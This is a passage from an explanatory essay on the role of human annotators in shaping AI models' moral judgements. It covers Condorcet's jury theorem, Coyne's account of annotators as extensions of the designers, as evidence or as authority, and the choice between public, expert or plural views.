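| Extending the designers' judgement | People who answer as the designers would | Someone has misjudged what the designers want | Yes, and the designers may overrule everyone |
| Giving evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge or experience | Someone is mistaken | Yes, if the majority is more likely to be right |
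| Giving evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or good judges of local opinion | The community is divided | No, because the division is part of what the designers want to know |
| Exercising authority | A random or representative group | The public disagrees, but the designers need a decision | Sometimes, if the procedure is fair to those who lose |

The case for majority voting about facts comes from Condorcet's jury theorem. If each of $n$ annotators (an odd number) independently has a probability $p$ of being right about a yes-or-no question, the probability that the majority is right is

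$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If each person has a 60% chance of being right, the majority verdict of three people is right 65% of the time, and that of 101 people about 98% of the time. If each person has only a 40% chance, the majority verdict of 101 people is right just 2% of the time, so a larger crowd is more likely to be wrong when its members tend to make the same error. Condorcet's jury theorem also requires people to judge independently, which Reddit commenters who read one another's verdicts don't do.

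When annotators give evidence about harm, a varied pool may be better than one that mirrors the population. Coyne points out that people often need to be in a particular situation to foresee how a decision would hurt them. A representative sample would include few frail parents facing a move to a care home, but those parents might notice harms that everyone else missed.

If annotators have authority, their majority can decide a question without claiming to have found the right answer. Coyne notes that people who lose a vote may still have reason to accept it, particularly if they have other chances to win. Majority voting is therefore harder to justify when the same minority keeps losing. Suppose that 60 readers always put children first in family disputes and 40 always put siblings first. The majority label will favour the 60 whenever the two conflict. If different people made up the majority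 each time, each reader would win about 60% of the time.

Coyne thinks annotators can have authority only if they are a random or representative group and the designers have agreed to be bound by their judgements. None of the annotator pools in the moral judgement studies meets both conditions. The Reddit commenters and the crowd workers behind Social Chemistry 101 chose to take part and had no mandate to decide how a machine should behave. Even the people in a probability sample have agreed only to answer a survey. Weighting their answers can improve the evidence about what a population thinks, but it can't give the respondents authority.

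Developers have used annotators in different roles. In a 2022 paper, OpenAI's researchers said they were aligning a model to their own preferences, and they favoured annotators who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. That year, Anthropic's researchers let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and didn't remove people for disagreeing. Coyne sees OpenAI's annotators as an extension of the researchers' judgement and Anthropic's as a source of evidence.

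If a company wants to know what the public finds offensive but removes annotators who disagree with its staff, it will mostly learn what its staff find offensive. If it then tells users that the public decided, it also appears to shift responsibility to the public for a choice it made itself.

Coyne recommends choosing annotators' role separately for each kind of question. He favours the extension account for a model's tone, because there is no objective answer and companies have a legitimate interest in how their products sound. Annotators give evidence of community standards when they judge what is offensive, and evidence of fact when they check a medicine's dosage. He favours authority for deciding whether a model should take sides in a political controversy.

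Moral dilemmas don't fit neatly into this scheme. Coyne thinks the evidence account is wrong for questions on which reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard exists. Whether the question about a sibling's education is of this kind is itself philosophically disputed. Someone who believes there is a right answer could treat the readers' judgements as evidence of it, while someone who doesn't would have to ask what entitles the 60 to decide for the 40.

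### The public, experts or several views

A company that matches its model to public opinion avoids imposing its own morality on millions of users. People also have to live with their neighbours' and relatives' judgements, so an accurate forecast of those judgements is useful even to someone who rejects them. But majorities can be badly wrong. A model that matched majority opinion among the free citizens of a slave-owning society might well have defended slavery, and later generations may judge today's majority views as harshly as we now judge support for slavery.

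Moral philosophers might correct some of these mistakes, because they are practised at finding inconsistencies and separating a principle from a habit. But it is hard to know whose judgement is better. In Kilov and colleagues' second experiment, the judges rated professional philosophers' answers no higher than those of the public on any of the five tasks. Philosophical training may not have helped with everyday dilemmas, or the judges may not have recognised where it had. The results fit both explanations, and using philosophers as judges would mean having them grade their own profession's answers.

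Popularity doesn't prove moral expertise. The philosopher Joshua May, who co-wrote the *Nature* paper, told UAB Reporter that many people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to that of the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. He argues that moral expertise requires more than plausible-sounding advice.

Panels of experts can also be unrepresentative. Kilov and colleagues used answers from nine philosophers they had recruited through their professional networks. Seven were men, and none was over 44. This matters less if the experts only point out relevant facts or faulty arguments than if they decide how much a brother's education should count against one's children's needs, because expertise in moral argument doesn't give anyone the right to settle that for other people.

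A model could instead present several views and let the user choose. The writer would learn why some readers put his children first and others put his brother first, and roughly how many took each side. This keeps the disagreement that a single label removes, which suits questions that still divide informed people.

Someone still has to decide which views to include. If 98% of people condemn a hit-and-run driver, presenting the other 2% as an equal side would be misleading. But excluding every view held by fewer than, say, 10% of people would sometimes leave out those with the most at stake, such as the frail parents. A reasonable approach would be to include small minorities when they are directly affected or offer an argument the majority hasn't answered, though deciding whether they meet either condition also takes moral judgement.

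Presenting several views also works only when the model gives advice. A model that manages the writer's bank account can describe both sides, but it must then either send the money or not. Its developers would have to decide in advance whose judgement it should follow, or require it to ask the writer first.
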